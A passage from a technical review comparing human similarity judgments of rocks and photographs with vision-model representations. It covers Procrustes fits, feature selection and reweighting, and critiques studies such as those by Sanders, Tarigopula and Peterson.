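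Noise in the human data can't explain the failure, because Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL reaches 0.745 on the same dimension. ResNet-50 does capture some color information, since it gets 0.655 on chromaticity. The chromaticity dimension also reflects some hue. Nosofsky and colleagues found that it separates warm colors from cool ones, and that plotting it against the red/green dimension gives something like a color circle.

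Training may partly explain the missing hue information. Hue does little to help a classifier when a red car and a green car get the same label. But ResNet-50's 2,048 features could still contain hue information that was lost when MDS reduced them to eight dimensions. MDS captures the largest differences first, and because most rocks are gray or brown, hue may contribute little to the distances between their activations.

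The alignment could lose hue too, because one rotation has to fit all eight dimensions. Nosofsky and colleagues point out that rotating separately for each attribute would give higher correlations. The 0.009 correlation for hue comes from the best overall alignment, so another direction through ResNet-50's points might correlate with hue more strongly. Predicting hue from all 2,048 features and testing the predictions on held-out rocks would show whether the features contain that information.

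### Keeping ten dimensions

GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when the researchers kept ten dimensions before rotating its points onto the eight human dimensions. The correlations for lightness, grain size and shininess hardly changed.

Two extra dimensions give the rotation more freedom, so some improvement would occur by chance, but with 360 rocks this effect is too small to explain a rise to 0.80. If a model's points were random, the best correlation between human hue and any direction in the model's space would be about 0.15 in eight dimensions and 0.17 in ten.

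The alignment also ignores the two dimensions it leaves unused, whereas M² with padding would count any variation in them as error. The ten-dimensional result is good evidence that GPT-4o's ratings contain the human dimensions, but it doesn't show that the whole configuration is closer to the human one. The study gives no ten-dimensional result for ResNet-50, where it would have been most informative, and the test on behavior uses eight dimensions again.

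### Predicting how people classify rocks

If a configuration captures what people see, it should help predict what they do in another task. Sanders and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people learned to sort igneous rocks into 10 categories. For each of 120 rocks, the data include the proportion of people who chose each category, or 1,200 proportions in all.

To predict them, the researchers used the Generalized Context Model, which Nosofsky introduced in 1986. It assumes that people remember the examples they have studied and compare each new object with all of them. Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel, in *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, had applied it to novices learning rock categories. The similarity of rock i to a remembered rock j falls with the distance between them:

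sᵢⱼ = exp(−c·dᵢⱼ)

If T(J) is the total similarity of rock i to the remembered examples of category J, the probability that people choose J is

P(J) = (1 − ε)·T(J)^γ / ΣT(K)^γ + ε/10

where the sum runs over all 10 categories K. The parameter c sets how fast similarity falls with distance, γ how strongly people favor the leading category, and ε how often they guess.

Suppose there are only two categories, granite and basalt, and c is 1. A new rock lies at distances 1 and 2 from two remembered granites and 2 and 3 from two remembered basalts. Its total similarity is 0.37 + 0.14 = 0.50 to granite (after rounding) and 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19 to basalt. With γ = 1 and no guessing, the model predicts that 73% of people will call it granite. With γ = 2, it predicts 88%.

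The basic version of the model has only these three parameters, which the researchers fitted separately for each configuration. An extended version gives each dimension its own weight and adds five rated attributes that matter for naming rocks, for 16 parameters in total. *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans* (Dickson, Maini and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these attributes, porphyritic texture, in which small fragments sit in a fine-grained background. People use such attributes when they learn the categories, even though the attributes did not show up in their similarity judgments.

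| Source of the eight dimensions | Variance explained, basic model | Variance explained, extended model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Human ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

In the basic model, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout predict people's choices better than the configuration built from people's own ratings. In the extended model, only GPT-4o does, by 0.6 percentage points.

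Qwen2.5-VL has a higher mean correlation with the human dimensions (0.760) than Llama 4 (0.722), yet it predicts classification much worse. One likely reason is that the basic model uses distances, which depend on how far the points spread along each dimension, and correlations don't measure that spread. Qwen2.5-VL's large gain in the extended model fits this explanation, but the extended model adds new attributes as well as weights. A version that adds only the weights would separate the two effects.

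### Noise, or knowledge of rocks?

Sanders and colleagues think GPT-4o does better because its ratings are less noisy. People get tired and disagree, and most pairs got only one or two human ratings, whereas GPT-4o rated every pair under the same conditions. On this view, GPT-4o's configuration is a cleaner measurement of the space that people use.

This is plausible, but GPT-4o may also recognize the rocks. The people who rated similarity knew no geology, while those in the classification experiment had learned the categories. If GPT-4o identifies two pictures as granite and rates them as more alike for that reason, its points will cluster by category, which helps to predict the choices of people who have learned those categories. The pictures came from the web and the human data have been public for years, so GPT-4o may even have been trained on some of this material. Dickson and colleagues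 provide some evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o's ratings of the same rocks on single attributes agreed well with people's for lightness and shininess, but less well for pegmatitic structure, one of the specialist attributes that help to identify a rock. This doesn't settle the question, because a model can identify granite without rating such attributes well.

Existing data could help decide. In a separate experiment, Nosofsky and colleagues had 71 people rate every pair among 30 of the rocks, one from each category. If GPT-4o's ratings predict those well-measured averages better than the sparse human configuration does, that would support the noise explanation. White, Daggett and Hout (2024) had 35 people arrange the 12 rocks within each category on a screen, as reported in *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories*. Knowing that all 12 rocks are granite, for example, doesn't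 help to arrange them, so a good match to these arrangements would have to come from the rocks' appearance.

### How strict the alignment was

The study's Procrustes fit scaled each dimension separately, which makes it more permissive than M². Let aₘ² be the squared spread of the human points on dimension m, and rₘ the correlation between the human and model coordinates on that dimension. After the best separate scaling, the mismatch on that dimension is aₘ²(1 − rₘ²), so the best rotation maximizes Σaₘ²rₘ². The spread of the model's points along a dimension doesn't affect the result.

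With one scale for all dimensions, it does. If bₘ² is the model's squared spread on the aligned dimension, the Procrustes fit for a given rotation is

fit = (Σaₘbₘrₘ)² / (Σaₘ² · Σbₘ²)

For the square and rectangle in the earlier worked example, the correlation is 1 on both dimensions although M² is 0.10.

The study reports the correlations but not the spreads, so readers can't calculate M². If the spreads were all equal, the fit would be the square of the mean correlation. That gives an M² of about 0.44 for GPT-4o with eight dimensions and 0.70 for ResNet-50, or somewhat less if another rotation fits better. These rough guesses suggest that a model with many correlations above 0.7 can still miss a large share of the human spread.

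The most useful addition would be M², computed with a single scale, and the spread of each aligned dimension. For ResNet-50, computing M² from all 2,048 features would show how much the result depends on the reduction to eight dimensions. A permutation test within the 30 categories and a noise ceiling would also help. The ceiling may be low because splitting the 253 people in half leaves, on average, less than one rating per pair in each half.

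### Later models

The vision-language models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so its ranking doesn't cover current ones. No one appears to have published a repeat with newer models. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, a web page about the group's research, describes ongoing work to train models to reproduce the spread of people's ratings of each rock. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (2026) also has GPT-4o and other models rate pairs of pictures, but it uses everyday objects and compares the models' ratings with people's using RSA.

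Newer models may do better on hue. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B in more than 68,000 trials. A formula designed to match human color perception was better than distances between raw color values at predicting which colors the models could tell apart. But telling two colors apart is a different task from judging how alike two rocks are. GPT-4o's ratings show that a model can register hue while giving it little weight in overall similarity.

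## Searching for the features that fit best

In the rock comparison, ResNet-50's points barely reflected red/green hue, but some of its 2,048 features may still have responded to it. A layer contains many features unrelated to how people judge similarity, and their variation counts as error when the whole layer is compared. Feature selection keeps some features unchanged and drops the rest, so it can show whether part of a layer matches people better than the whole layer does.

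### Why the best subset is hard to find

Let F be a set of features and D(F) the Procrustes distance M² between the human points and the network points built from those features alone. The task is to find the F with the smallest D(F).

A larger set of features can fit worse than a smaller one. Procrustes analysis does not weight features separately, so an unrelated feature worsens the fit, as the background pattern did in the earlier padding example. In ordinary regression, an extra feature never worsens the fit to the data used, because the regression can give it a weight of zero.

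Trying every subset works only when there are few features. There are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 features from 4,096, and a computer that scored a billion subsets a second would need more than 11 trillion years to score them all. Allowing subsets of any size raises the count to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with 1,234 digits.

At least each score is cheap. For feature j, with centred column yⱼ, compute zⱼ = Xᵀyⱼ once, which is a list of k numbers. For any subset, add up the k by k tables zⱼzⱼᵀ and call the total G. The singular values that M² needs are the square roots of G's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ, so

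D(F) = 1 − (√λ₁ + … + √λₖ)² / (‖X‖² · Σ|yⱼ|²)

where the sum runs over the features in F. Adding or removing a feature changes one term in G and one in the sum. The cost of a score therefore depends on the number of human dimensions, but not on the number of objects or the size of the subset.

A small example shows how a search for the best-fitting features can go wrong. The objects are the red cup, blue cup, blue bowl and red bowl from the earlier square, and the network has three features. Feature A has centered activations of 2, 0, −2 and 0 for the four objects, in that order, so it mixes color with shape. Feature B (1.3, −1.3, −0.7, 0.7) mostly follows color, and feature C (1.3, 0.7, −0.7, −1.3) mostly separates cups from bowls.

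| Features kept | M² |
|---|---|
| A | 0.50 |
| B alone, or C alone | 0.54 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.19 |
| B and C | 0.08 |
| A, B and C | 0.11 |

The best subset is B and C, even though A is the best single feature.

### Ranking, adding, removing and breeding

The fastest method scores each feature once, either by how well it fits on its own or, as in the pseudocode below, by how much worse the fit gets when it is removed.

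```
RANKING
for each feature j:
    importance[j] = D(all features except j) − D(all features)
sort the features, most important first
for m = 1 to p:
    record D(the first m features)
return the first m features with the smallest D
```

This requires computing about 2p scores for p features, or about 8,192 for 4,096 features. Ranking features by their own fit would put A first and select A and B as the best pair. Ranking them by removal works better here, because removing A lowers M² from 0.11 to 0.08, while removing either B or C raises it to 0.19.

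Removal scores fail when features duplicate each other. Suppose a network has two identical color features, a shape feature that separates cups from bowls, and a weak feature unrelated to color or shape, with 4% of the spread of the others. Removing one color feature does no harm, because the other remains, and it improves the balance between color and shape. Both color features therefore rank below the unrelated feature, which the chosen set then includes.

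Forward addition rescores the candidates after every choice, so it notices when a feature merely repeats one already chosen.

```
FORWARD ADDITION
F = empty set
repeat until F has q features or no addition lowers D:
    find the feature j outside F with the smallest D(F plus j)
    add j to F
return F
```

Choosing 10 of 4,096 features requires computing about 41,000 scores. The weakness of forward addition is that it can't undo an early choice. In the example, it takes A, then B or C, then the remaining feature, and stops at 0.11 without trying B and C without A. Checking after each addition whether removing an earlier feature would improve the fit would fix this case, but it would require computing more scores.

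```
BACKWARD REMOVAL
F = all features
repeat until F has one feature:
    find the feature j in F with the smallest D(F without j)
    remove j from F and record D(F)
return the set with the smallest recorded D
```

Backward removal starts from all three features, drops A, and finds the best pair. But if the researchers want a single feature, they end up with B or C at 0.54, because the method has already dropped A. It is also the slowest of these methods, since it computes about 8.4 million scores for 4,096 features. With that many features, each removal barely changes M², so noise in the judgments can determine many of the early removals.

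A genetic search keeps a population of subsets and combines the better ones.

```
GENETIC SEARCH
P = 30 random subsets of q features
repeat 500 times:
    pick two subsets from P, favoring those with small D
    make two new subsets by mixing their features
    swap a few features at random, keeping q in each
    add the new subsets to P and drop the two worst
return the best subset found
```

The population size and number of rounds come from *Structure preserving feature selection in PARAFAC using a genetic algorithm* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2003), which scored subsets by a Procrustes match. PARAFAC is a method for summarizing data with more than two directions, such as scores for several breads by several judges on several attributes. For ten breads, the search chose five of 11 attributes that kept 98.0% of the structure of the full data, compared with 94.0% for a simpler rule. It would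 have been easy to try all 462 possible sets of five attributes. A genetic search is better justified for the paper's other dataset, which has 199 chemical measurements per sample.

A genetic search can replace any feature at any time, so it can move past suboptimal subsets where forward addition and backward removal get stuck. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, and separate runs can produce different results. The settings also need adjusting for large layers. Wu and colleagues give a mutation rate of 0.02 per variable as an example, which would alter about 82 of 4,096 features in every new subset. Purely random search, which draws subsets and keeps the best, is simpler but doesn't use earlier draws to guide later ones.

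### Krzanowski's criterion

Statisticians used Procrustes analysis to select variables long before anyone applied it to deep networks. Krzanowski (1987), in *Selection of Variables to Preserve Multivariate Data Structure, Using Principal Components*, wanted a few variables that would preserve the main structure of a dataset. Andrade, Gómez-Carracedo and colleagues (2004), in *Procrustes rotation in analytical chemistry, a tutorial*, set out his method step by step:

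1. Decide how many dimensions r matter, and compute the first r principal components of the full data. These points are the target.
2. Leave out each variable in turn, recompute the first r components, and measure their Procrustes distance from the target.
3. Permanently remove the variable whose absence changed the configuration least.
4. Repeat with the remaining variables until only r are left.

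Andrade and colleagues applied this method to soil from 95 places in and around A Coruña in Spain, with 12 measurements per place in each of four seasons. Two dimensions were enough, so the method kept two variables. In autumn, winter and spring these were cobalt, which reflects the local rock, and lead, which reflects traffic pollution. In summer they were lead and cadmium. Cadmium had come third in the other seasons, so a small difference in the data can change which variables are kept. Plots based on two measurements still showed the main groups of places.

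The method spread to other fields. Dijksterhuis, Frøst and Byrne (2002), in *Selection of a subset of variables*, minimized the Procrustes loss between a subset and the full set in food research. *Gene selection for microarray data analysis using principal component analysis* (2005) applied Krzanowski's strategy to a cancer dataset with very many genes, where it preserved the original structure better than several rival methods. A later paper, *A stopping rule for structure-preserving variable selection*, covers when to stop removing variables.

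Krzanowski's method uses the full dataset as its target, so when applied to a network it finds a small set of features that reproduces the whole layer, including the ways it differs from people. Finding human-like features requires replacing that target with the human points X. The original version can still be used first to remove redundant features. Because it doesn't use the human judgments, it can do this without biasing the later comparison in the network's favor.

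### A subset depends on the network's axes

Rotating a layer doesn't change the distances between objects, so M² for the whole layer stays the same. But rotation replaces the columns with mixtures of the old ones, so M² for a subset of columns can change.

Suppose a network has three features with equal spread for the four cups and bowls. One follows color, one separates cups from bowls, and one responds to an unrelated background. M² is 0.33 with all three features and 0 without the background feature. Suppose the layer is then rotated by 45 degrees, so that two equal mixtures of the cup-bowl and background features replace the originals. M² for all three features is still 0.33, but the best subset, color with either mixture, only lowers it to 0.27. The rotated layer contains the same information, but no subset of its features separates the cup-bowl difference from the background.

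The network's own axes are not completely arbitrary. A convolutional network sets each unit's negative totals to zero, and applying the same step to a rotated layer would give different results. This is a reason to treat units as meaningful parts of the network, but not to assume that people use the same parts. In *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025) warn against assuming a one-to-one correspondence between network features and psychological ones, because combinations of other units can express a unit's activation.

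Researchers can avoid the dependence on units by selecting among principal components, which stay the same, apart from their signs, when the layer rotates. However, a different set of objects gives different components, whereas a given unit is the same for every picture. The choice between units and components doesn't affect a method that can mix all the features freely, which is one advantage of learned weights.

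### Pruning a network to match human judgments

Researchers at the University of Trento have tested feature selection on ratings from *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017). The ratings cover six sets of 120 photographs: animals, means of transport, fruits, vegetables, furniture and a mixture. People rated all 7,140 pairs within each set.

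The Trento studies use a form of RSA instead of Procrustes distance. They compute how similar the network's activations are for each pair of pictures, using only the features they keep, and correlate these similarities with the human ones. The score in the tables below is R², the squared correlation.

In *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023) used the 4,096 units just before the output layer of VGG-19 (Simonyan and Zisserman). They held out 24 pictures and used the other 96 to rank the units by the effect of removing each one. Then they put the units back one at a time, most important first, kept the set with the highest R², and computed R² for the 24 held-out pictures. They did this five times in all, so that every picture was held out once.

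| Picture set | R², all 4,096 units | R², selected units | Average number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.75 | 807 |
| Transport | 0.51 | 0.55 | 647 |
| Fruits | 0.33 | 0.39 | 563 |
| Furniture | 0.29 | 0.38 | 557 |
| Mixture | 0.43 | 0.56 | 830 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.41 | 605 |

Selecting features improved the fit for all six sets when tested on pictures not used in the selection. This is good evidence that some units in the layer obscure a geometry closer to the human one.

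The researchers also tried slower searches. Averaged over the six sets, R² on held-out pictures was 0.51 for ranking, 0.50 for backward removal, 0.48 for forward addition and 0.41 for all the units. A search that removed the most useful unit at each step averaged 0.40, and fell to 0.19 on the mixture. Ranking, the crudest method, therefore did at least as well as the more thorough searches. This may be because a thorough search also fits more of the noise in the training pictures. However, the comparison is imperfect because the researchers saved time by starting backward removal from only 1,500 units and stopping the slower searches early. Backward removal did find smaller sets of units, matching the score of 0.75 for animals with 408 units instead of 806.

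A harder test used two other sets of 144 pictures from the same 48 categories, judged by different people. Selecting units on one set and testing them on the other raised R² from 0.25 to 0.29 in one direction and from 0.22 to 0.25 in the other. When Tarigopula and colleagues selected and tested units within a single set, still using held-out pictures for the test, R² rose by 0.08 for each set, about twice as much. Part of the benefit of pruning therefore seems specific to a particular group of people or collection of pictures.

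### From selected features to parts of a picture

In *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) moved the selection to the 512 feature maps of the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They switched off one map at a time, let the change pass through to the later layers, and recorded how much the correlation with human similarity fell. They call this drop the map's alignment importance.

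Feature maps keep their spatial layout, so the same scores can show which parts of a picture matter. For each picture, the researchers computed every map's importance from that picture's similarities to the other 119. They set negative scores to zero, averaged the maps using the remaining scores as weights, and laid the result over the picture as a heatmap. For a truck with a banner of colorful peppers, a model of human gaze highlighted the banner, while the heatmap highlighted the area around the wheels. Focusing on that area makes sense for comparing vehicles, because the lower part of a truck distinguishes it from cars, motorcycles and trains.

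The heatmaps are less reliable than such examples suggest. The researchers made them with two versions of the network, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Ecoset. The median correlation between the two versions' heatmaps was 0.80 for animals but only 0.56 for vegetables. Outside the animal set, around 10% of pictures had correlations below 0.2. A single map also had very little effect on overall agreement. Average importance was rarely above 0.001, so the order of the less important maps may be mostly noise.

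Selecting maps improved predictions in all six picture sets and for every network tested, including several with quite different designs. But Truong and colleagues held out 20% of the pairs rather than 20% of the pictures, so the pictures in a test pair also appeared in training pairs. If a cup and a mug are a test pair, for example, the training pairs still include the cup with a hammer and the mug with a bowl. The selected maps can therefore fit accidental features of those photographs, which makes the test easier than Tarigopula and colleagues' test on new pictures.

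### Different categories, different features

Bavaresco and colleagues asked whether the same features work for every category. They ranked and selected units separately for each of the six picture sets, keeping between 543 and 928 of the 4,096. To compare two selections, they used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared units divided by the sum of the two selections' sizes. It is 1 when the selections are identical and 0 when they share no units.

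Fruits and vegetables had the largest overlap, 0.28. Among the other pairs of single categories, the overlap was between 0.13 and 0.20. The paper puts the overlap expected by chance at 0.04 to 0.1 and concludes that the selections share more than random sets would. That range looks too low. If two random sets have a and b of p units, the expected Dice coefficient is about

2ab / [p(a + b)]

which gives 0.14 to 0.20 for sets of these sizes. Except for fruits and vegetables, the selections overlap about as much as random sets do.

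Chance could also explain why only one unit was selected for all five single categories, while roughly 1,560 were selected for none. Five independent random draws of the same sizes would leave out about 1,610 units and include at most one unit in all five. So the units that were never selected may still be relevant to human similarity.

These numbers could mean that categories depend on different features, or that each selection is largely arbitrary. To help decide between these explanations, Bavaresco and colleagues divided each set's pairs into a more similar half and a less similar half, split each half at random into two parts, and selected units for each part. They repeated the random split 100 times. For the more similar pairs, the average overlap between the units selected for the two parts was between 0.59 and 0.69. Selections for different categories overlapped far less, at 0.16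 to 0.19. For the less similar pairs, the overlap between the two parts' selections varied more, from 0.24 for transport to 0.71 for animals.

Selection is therefore fairly repeatable within a category, which supports the claim that different categories draw on different features. However, both parts contain the same 120 pictures. If many of the animal photographs share a kind of background, units that respond to that background could appear in both selections. The paper raises a similar concern, that pruning can pick up background features when they vary together with the object's shape. Repeating the experiment with a different 60 pictures in each part would show how much of the agreement depends on these particular photographs rather than on animals in general.

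### Replacing the correlation with M²

A search scored by M² would probably choose different units from one scored by correlating similarity tables, partly because a correlation ignores any constant added to all the values. Suppose a network has six features. The first two match the human square exactly, and each of the other four has an activation of 2 for a different object and 0 for the rest. These four features add 8 to the squared distance between every pair of objects. The squared distances still correlate perfectly with the human ones, so a search scored by that correlation gains nothing by dropping all four features. Dropping them does, however, lower M² from 0.20 to 0.

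The two methods also treat activation strength differently. Tarigopula and colleagues compare two pictures by correlating their activations, which removes differences in overall strength between pictures. M² keeps those differences unless researchers first normalize each picture's activations. They then have to repeat the normalization for every subset, so the quick formula for D(F) no longer works.

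The limit on very small subsets is stricter under M². With q features, the network points span at most q dimensions, so they can reproduce at most the share of the human spread that lies along its q largest dimensions. If the human spread is divided equally among eight dimensions, four features can't achieve a fit above 0.5. A correlation has no such fixed limit, although it will usually also be lower when dimensions are missing.

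Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Object Space is Embodied*, minimized the Procrustes distance itself. They asked whether the similarity of coffee mugs depends on how people would handle them as well as on how they look. Twelve people made 6,272 odd-one-out choices among photographs of 22 mugs, and the researchers used nonmetric MDS to turn these choices into a point in seven dimensions for each mug. Another 19 people answered questions about how they would grasp and move each mug. The researchers reduced these answers to six principal components, and reduced the responses of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, to 19 components.

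With 25 components, they could try every combination of up to seven, or about 726,000 subsets. The best match to the full seven-dimensional human configuration used the first three handling components and four visual ones. The smallest distance overall came from matching two handling components and one visual component to a three-dimensional part of the human configuration.

The mixture of the two kinds of component is weaker evidence than it seems. Seven components chosen at random from the 25 would include at least three handling components about 19% of the time. The reported minimum was also calculated on the same 22 mugs used in the search. With so few objects, even seven unrelated dimensions of equal spread can produce a fit of up to 7/21, or 0.33, before any searching. Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence for handling from a regression that involved no search over subsets. In that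 regression, the network's visual features explained 17% of the variance in dissimilarity, and adding handling explained a further 49%.

### How searching manufactures a fit

A large search can turn up features that match people by accident. Suppose all 4,096 features are random noise and there are 30 objects. The correlation between a random feature and a given human dimension averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√29, or about 0.19. But the largest of the 4,096 correlations, ignoring sign, is usually more than three standard deviations from zero, at about 0.6. That feature would look like an impressive discovery if someone reported it alone. With 100 objects the largest correlation is about 0.36, and with 360 it is about 0.2.

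Combining features that match the human data by chance can also produce a good Procrustes fit. Suppose the human points vary equally along eight dimensions and the random features all have the same spread. With 30 objects, an average of 8/29, or 28%, of a feature's squared spread lies along the human dimensions. For the 1% of features that match best, the average is about 61%. Those 41 features alone give a fit of about 0.58, compared with 0.28 for the whole layer, though none is related to the objects. With 360 objects, the same selection raises the fit only from 0.02 to 0.06.

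Real features are correlated, so 4,096 units give fewer than 4,096 independent chances of a lucky match. But researchers often also try several layers, networks and subset sizes, and each of these choices adds to the bias. A permutation test has to repeat the whole search for every shuffle, just as it does when researchers choose the best layer.

### Selecting inside cross-validation

The cure is to test the chosen features on objects that had no influence on the choice. In nested cross-validation, an inner loop makes the decisions and an outer loop tests them:

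1. Divide the objects into five groups, keeping all photographs of the same object together, and set one group aside.
2. Use the other four groups for everything that could be tuned, including the choice of layer, the principal components and the search itself.
3. To decide how many features to keep, split these four groups again. Search on one part, score the results on the other, and take the number that does best on average. Then repeat the search with that number on all four groups.
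4. Fix the chosen features, along with the shift, rotation and scale that fit them to the human points.
5. Apply all of these to the group set aside, and divide the squared mismatch by the squared spread of its human points. This is the held-out M².
6. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside, and average the five results.

Keeping the rotation fixed in step 4 matters because a held-out group is small. With 24 objects and eight equal dimensions, a new rotation could give unrelated features a fit of up to 8/23, or about 0.35.

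With the rotation and scale fixed, the held-out M² can exceed 1. Placing every object at the center of the human points gives an M² of 1, so a larger value means the fitted points do worse than this baseline. If the features are noise, the held-out M² should be about 1 plus the fit on the training objects. The 41 lucky features, with a training fit of 0.58, would therefore have a held-out M² of about 1.58.

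Running MDS once on all the objects lets judgments about held-out objects slightly shift the human points used for training. Researchers can check whether this affects the result by repeating the search with training points from an MDS of the training objects alone. They can also split the participants, using one group's judgments for the search and another's for the test, so that fitting the first group's errors doesn't improve the test score.

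### Random subsets and repeated searches

Dropping features at random can also change M², so a held-out M² below that of the whole layer doesn't prove that the search found the right features. A fairer test compares the selected set with many random subsets of the same size, each fitted to the training objects and scored on the held-out ones in the same way. If the selected set beats nearly all of them, the human judgments helped to choose it. Tarigopula and colleagues compared pruning with the full layer but not with random subsets. They used random sets of matching size only to check whether reweighting works on small sets.

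The random subsets are best drawn from features that respond to at least some of the pictures, because otherwise a search could beat them just by avoiding features that never respond. A stricter comparison also matches the spread of the random subsets to that of the selected features, because M² gives strong features more influence.

Researchers should also check whether repeated searches choose the same features. Five-fold cross-validation gives five selections, but they aren't independent because the training sets overlap. With 120 pictures, any two rounds share 72 of their 96 training pictures. Running two searches on separate halves of the objects is a stricter test. If each search selects q of p features, the Dice coefficient expected by chance is q/p, so an overlap of 0.2 is no better than chance when each search keeps a fifth of the layer.

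When two searches select few of the same features, they may have fitted noise, or the layer may contain near-duplicate features and each search may have picked different copies. To find out which, researchers can run new pictures through the network and compute M² between the configurations from the two selections. Near-duplicates give a small M² despite the low overlap. In that case, researchers can describe the geometry that the selected features share, but they have no grounds for singling out particular units as human-like.

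## Reweighting features instead of selecting them

Feature selection gives each feature a weight of 1 or 0. Reweighting keeps all the features but multiplies each by its own weight, or combines features into new ones, to fit human judgments better. This helps when a network has the right features in the wrong proportions. For example, halving the color feature of the earlier rectangle turns it into the human square, whereas dropping either feature would raise M² to 0.50.

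Reweighting is not a similarity transformation, so a low M² afterward means that an altered version of the network closely fits the human data. How much can be inferred about the original network depends on how freely the method could alter it and whether researchers tested the fit on new objects.

### One weight per feature

The ratings used in the pruning studies come from *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, where Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths introduced the simplest form of reweighting. They modeled the similarity of pictures i and j as

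sᵢⱼ = w₁fᵢ₁fⱼ₁ + w₂fᵢ₂fⱼ₂ + … + wₚfᵢₚfⱼₚ

where fᵢ₁ is the activation of feature 1 for picture i, and w₁ is that feature's weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary dot product. In the human square, the red cup has a dot product of 0 with both the blue cup and the red bowl. The centred network points give −3 and 3 instead. A weight of 1/4 on the color feature makes both 0. This is the same as halving the feature, because the weight multiplies a product of two activations.

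Finding the weights is a regression problem in which each pair of pictures is a case and the product of each feature's values for the two pictures is a predictor. With 4,096 features and 7,140 pairs, an ordinary regression could explain up to 57% of the variance in random ratings. Peterson and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. They chose λ by cross-validation.

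More than 1,200 people rated the pairs from 0 to 10, with ten ratings for each pair. VGG-19 predicted these ratings best of the networks tested.

| Picture set | R², unweighted | R², weighted, new pictures | R², weighted, new pairs | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Transport | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
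| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mixture | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The paper's main result is the scores for new pairs, but these test pairs contain pictures that also appear in training pairs. The scores for new pictures come from a stricter control, in which no picture appears in both training and test pairs. Averaged over the six sets, R² rises from 0.37 to 0.68 for new pairs but only to 0.49 for new pictures, so about three fifths of the apparent gain depends on having seen the pictures before. The remaining improvement is still substantial and occurs in every set.

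To check for overfitting, the researchers shuffled the regression table, and R² never exceeded 0.01. But they shuffled pairs rather than pictures, which also broke the connection between pairs that share a picture. The check therefore couldn't detect leakage through shared pictures.

The weights are specific to each set. When Peterson and colleagues applied weights learned on one set to another, R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 and was always lower than without weights. They also report that weights learned on five sets together predict the sixth well, with R² between 0.53 and 0.63. These figures are hard to accept because the score for fruits is 0.63, although weights trained on fruits themselves reached only 0.36 on new pictures. The lowest score is also for animals, otherwise the easiest set. Both results would be expected if the scores came from the five training sets rather than the sixth.

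A second experiment gives better evidence that the weights generalize within a set. The researchers used the weights to compute similarities among 120 new pictures of each kind, grouped the pictures by those similarities, and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People learned these groups more easily than groups based on the unweighted network, so the weights had captured something about how people see these kinds of object, beyond the ratings of particular photographs.

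Procrustes analysis compares sets of points, but reweighted similarities can't always be represented as points. Peterson and colleagues allowed negative weights, which make two pictures less similar when they share a strong feature. No set of points has dot products that match such similarities for every possible picture. If no weight is negative, researchers can multiply each column of Y by the square root of its weight and compute M² as usual. With 4,096 features, reweighting can change 4,095 independent ratios between weights, which a similarity transformation keeps fixed. A good score on new pictures shows that the network's units carry the information people use, but not that the network gives it the same importance as people do.

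### Mixing the features

Weighting single units makes sense only if the units are meaningful. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, object that a network's axes are arbitrary, because its final layer could undo any rotation of the features before it. They therefore allowed every feature to mix with every other, using the similarity

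sᵢⱼ = zᵢᵀWzⱼ

where zᵢ is the list of activations for picture i and W is a square table of weights. Peterson and colleagues' model is the special case in which W is zero except on its diagonal.

The data were 112,784 comparisons among 208 bird photographs, each recording which of two birds people found more like a third. Guessing would be right half the time. Unweighted features from VGG-16 predicted 67.8% of the choices, Peterson and colleagues' method of one weight per feature predicted 78.0%, and the best full map predicted 90.3%. A full map also did better than one weight per feature when the researchers first reduced the activations to principal components, however many they kept.

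A full map has far more freedom than one weight per feature. For 4,096 features, even a symmetric W contains about 8.4 million separate numbers. If there are at least n − 1 independent features, some linear map can turn the n network points into any configuration. With 208 birds and 4,096 features, M² could be zero on the training pictures even after shuffling the human points, so a good fit to those pictures is not evidence that the network's features match human similarity.

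The 90.3% accuracy comes from new comparisons among the same birds. Accuracy fell on new photographs, but the methods ranked in the same order. This ranking is more dependable than the accuracy figure, and it suggests that some of what people respond to is captured by combinations of units.

The best map also allowed the similarity of A to B to differ from that of B to A. Attarian and colleagues conclude that human similarity is asymmetric, as Tversky had argued. But their symmetric version took dot products of transformed points, so no picture could have a negative similarity to itself. The asymmetric version removed that restriction too, and either change could explain the improvement. Testing a symmetric W without the restriction would separate the two explanations. Procrustes analysis can use only the version based on transformed points.

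### Compressing to a few dimensions

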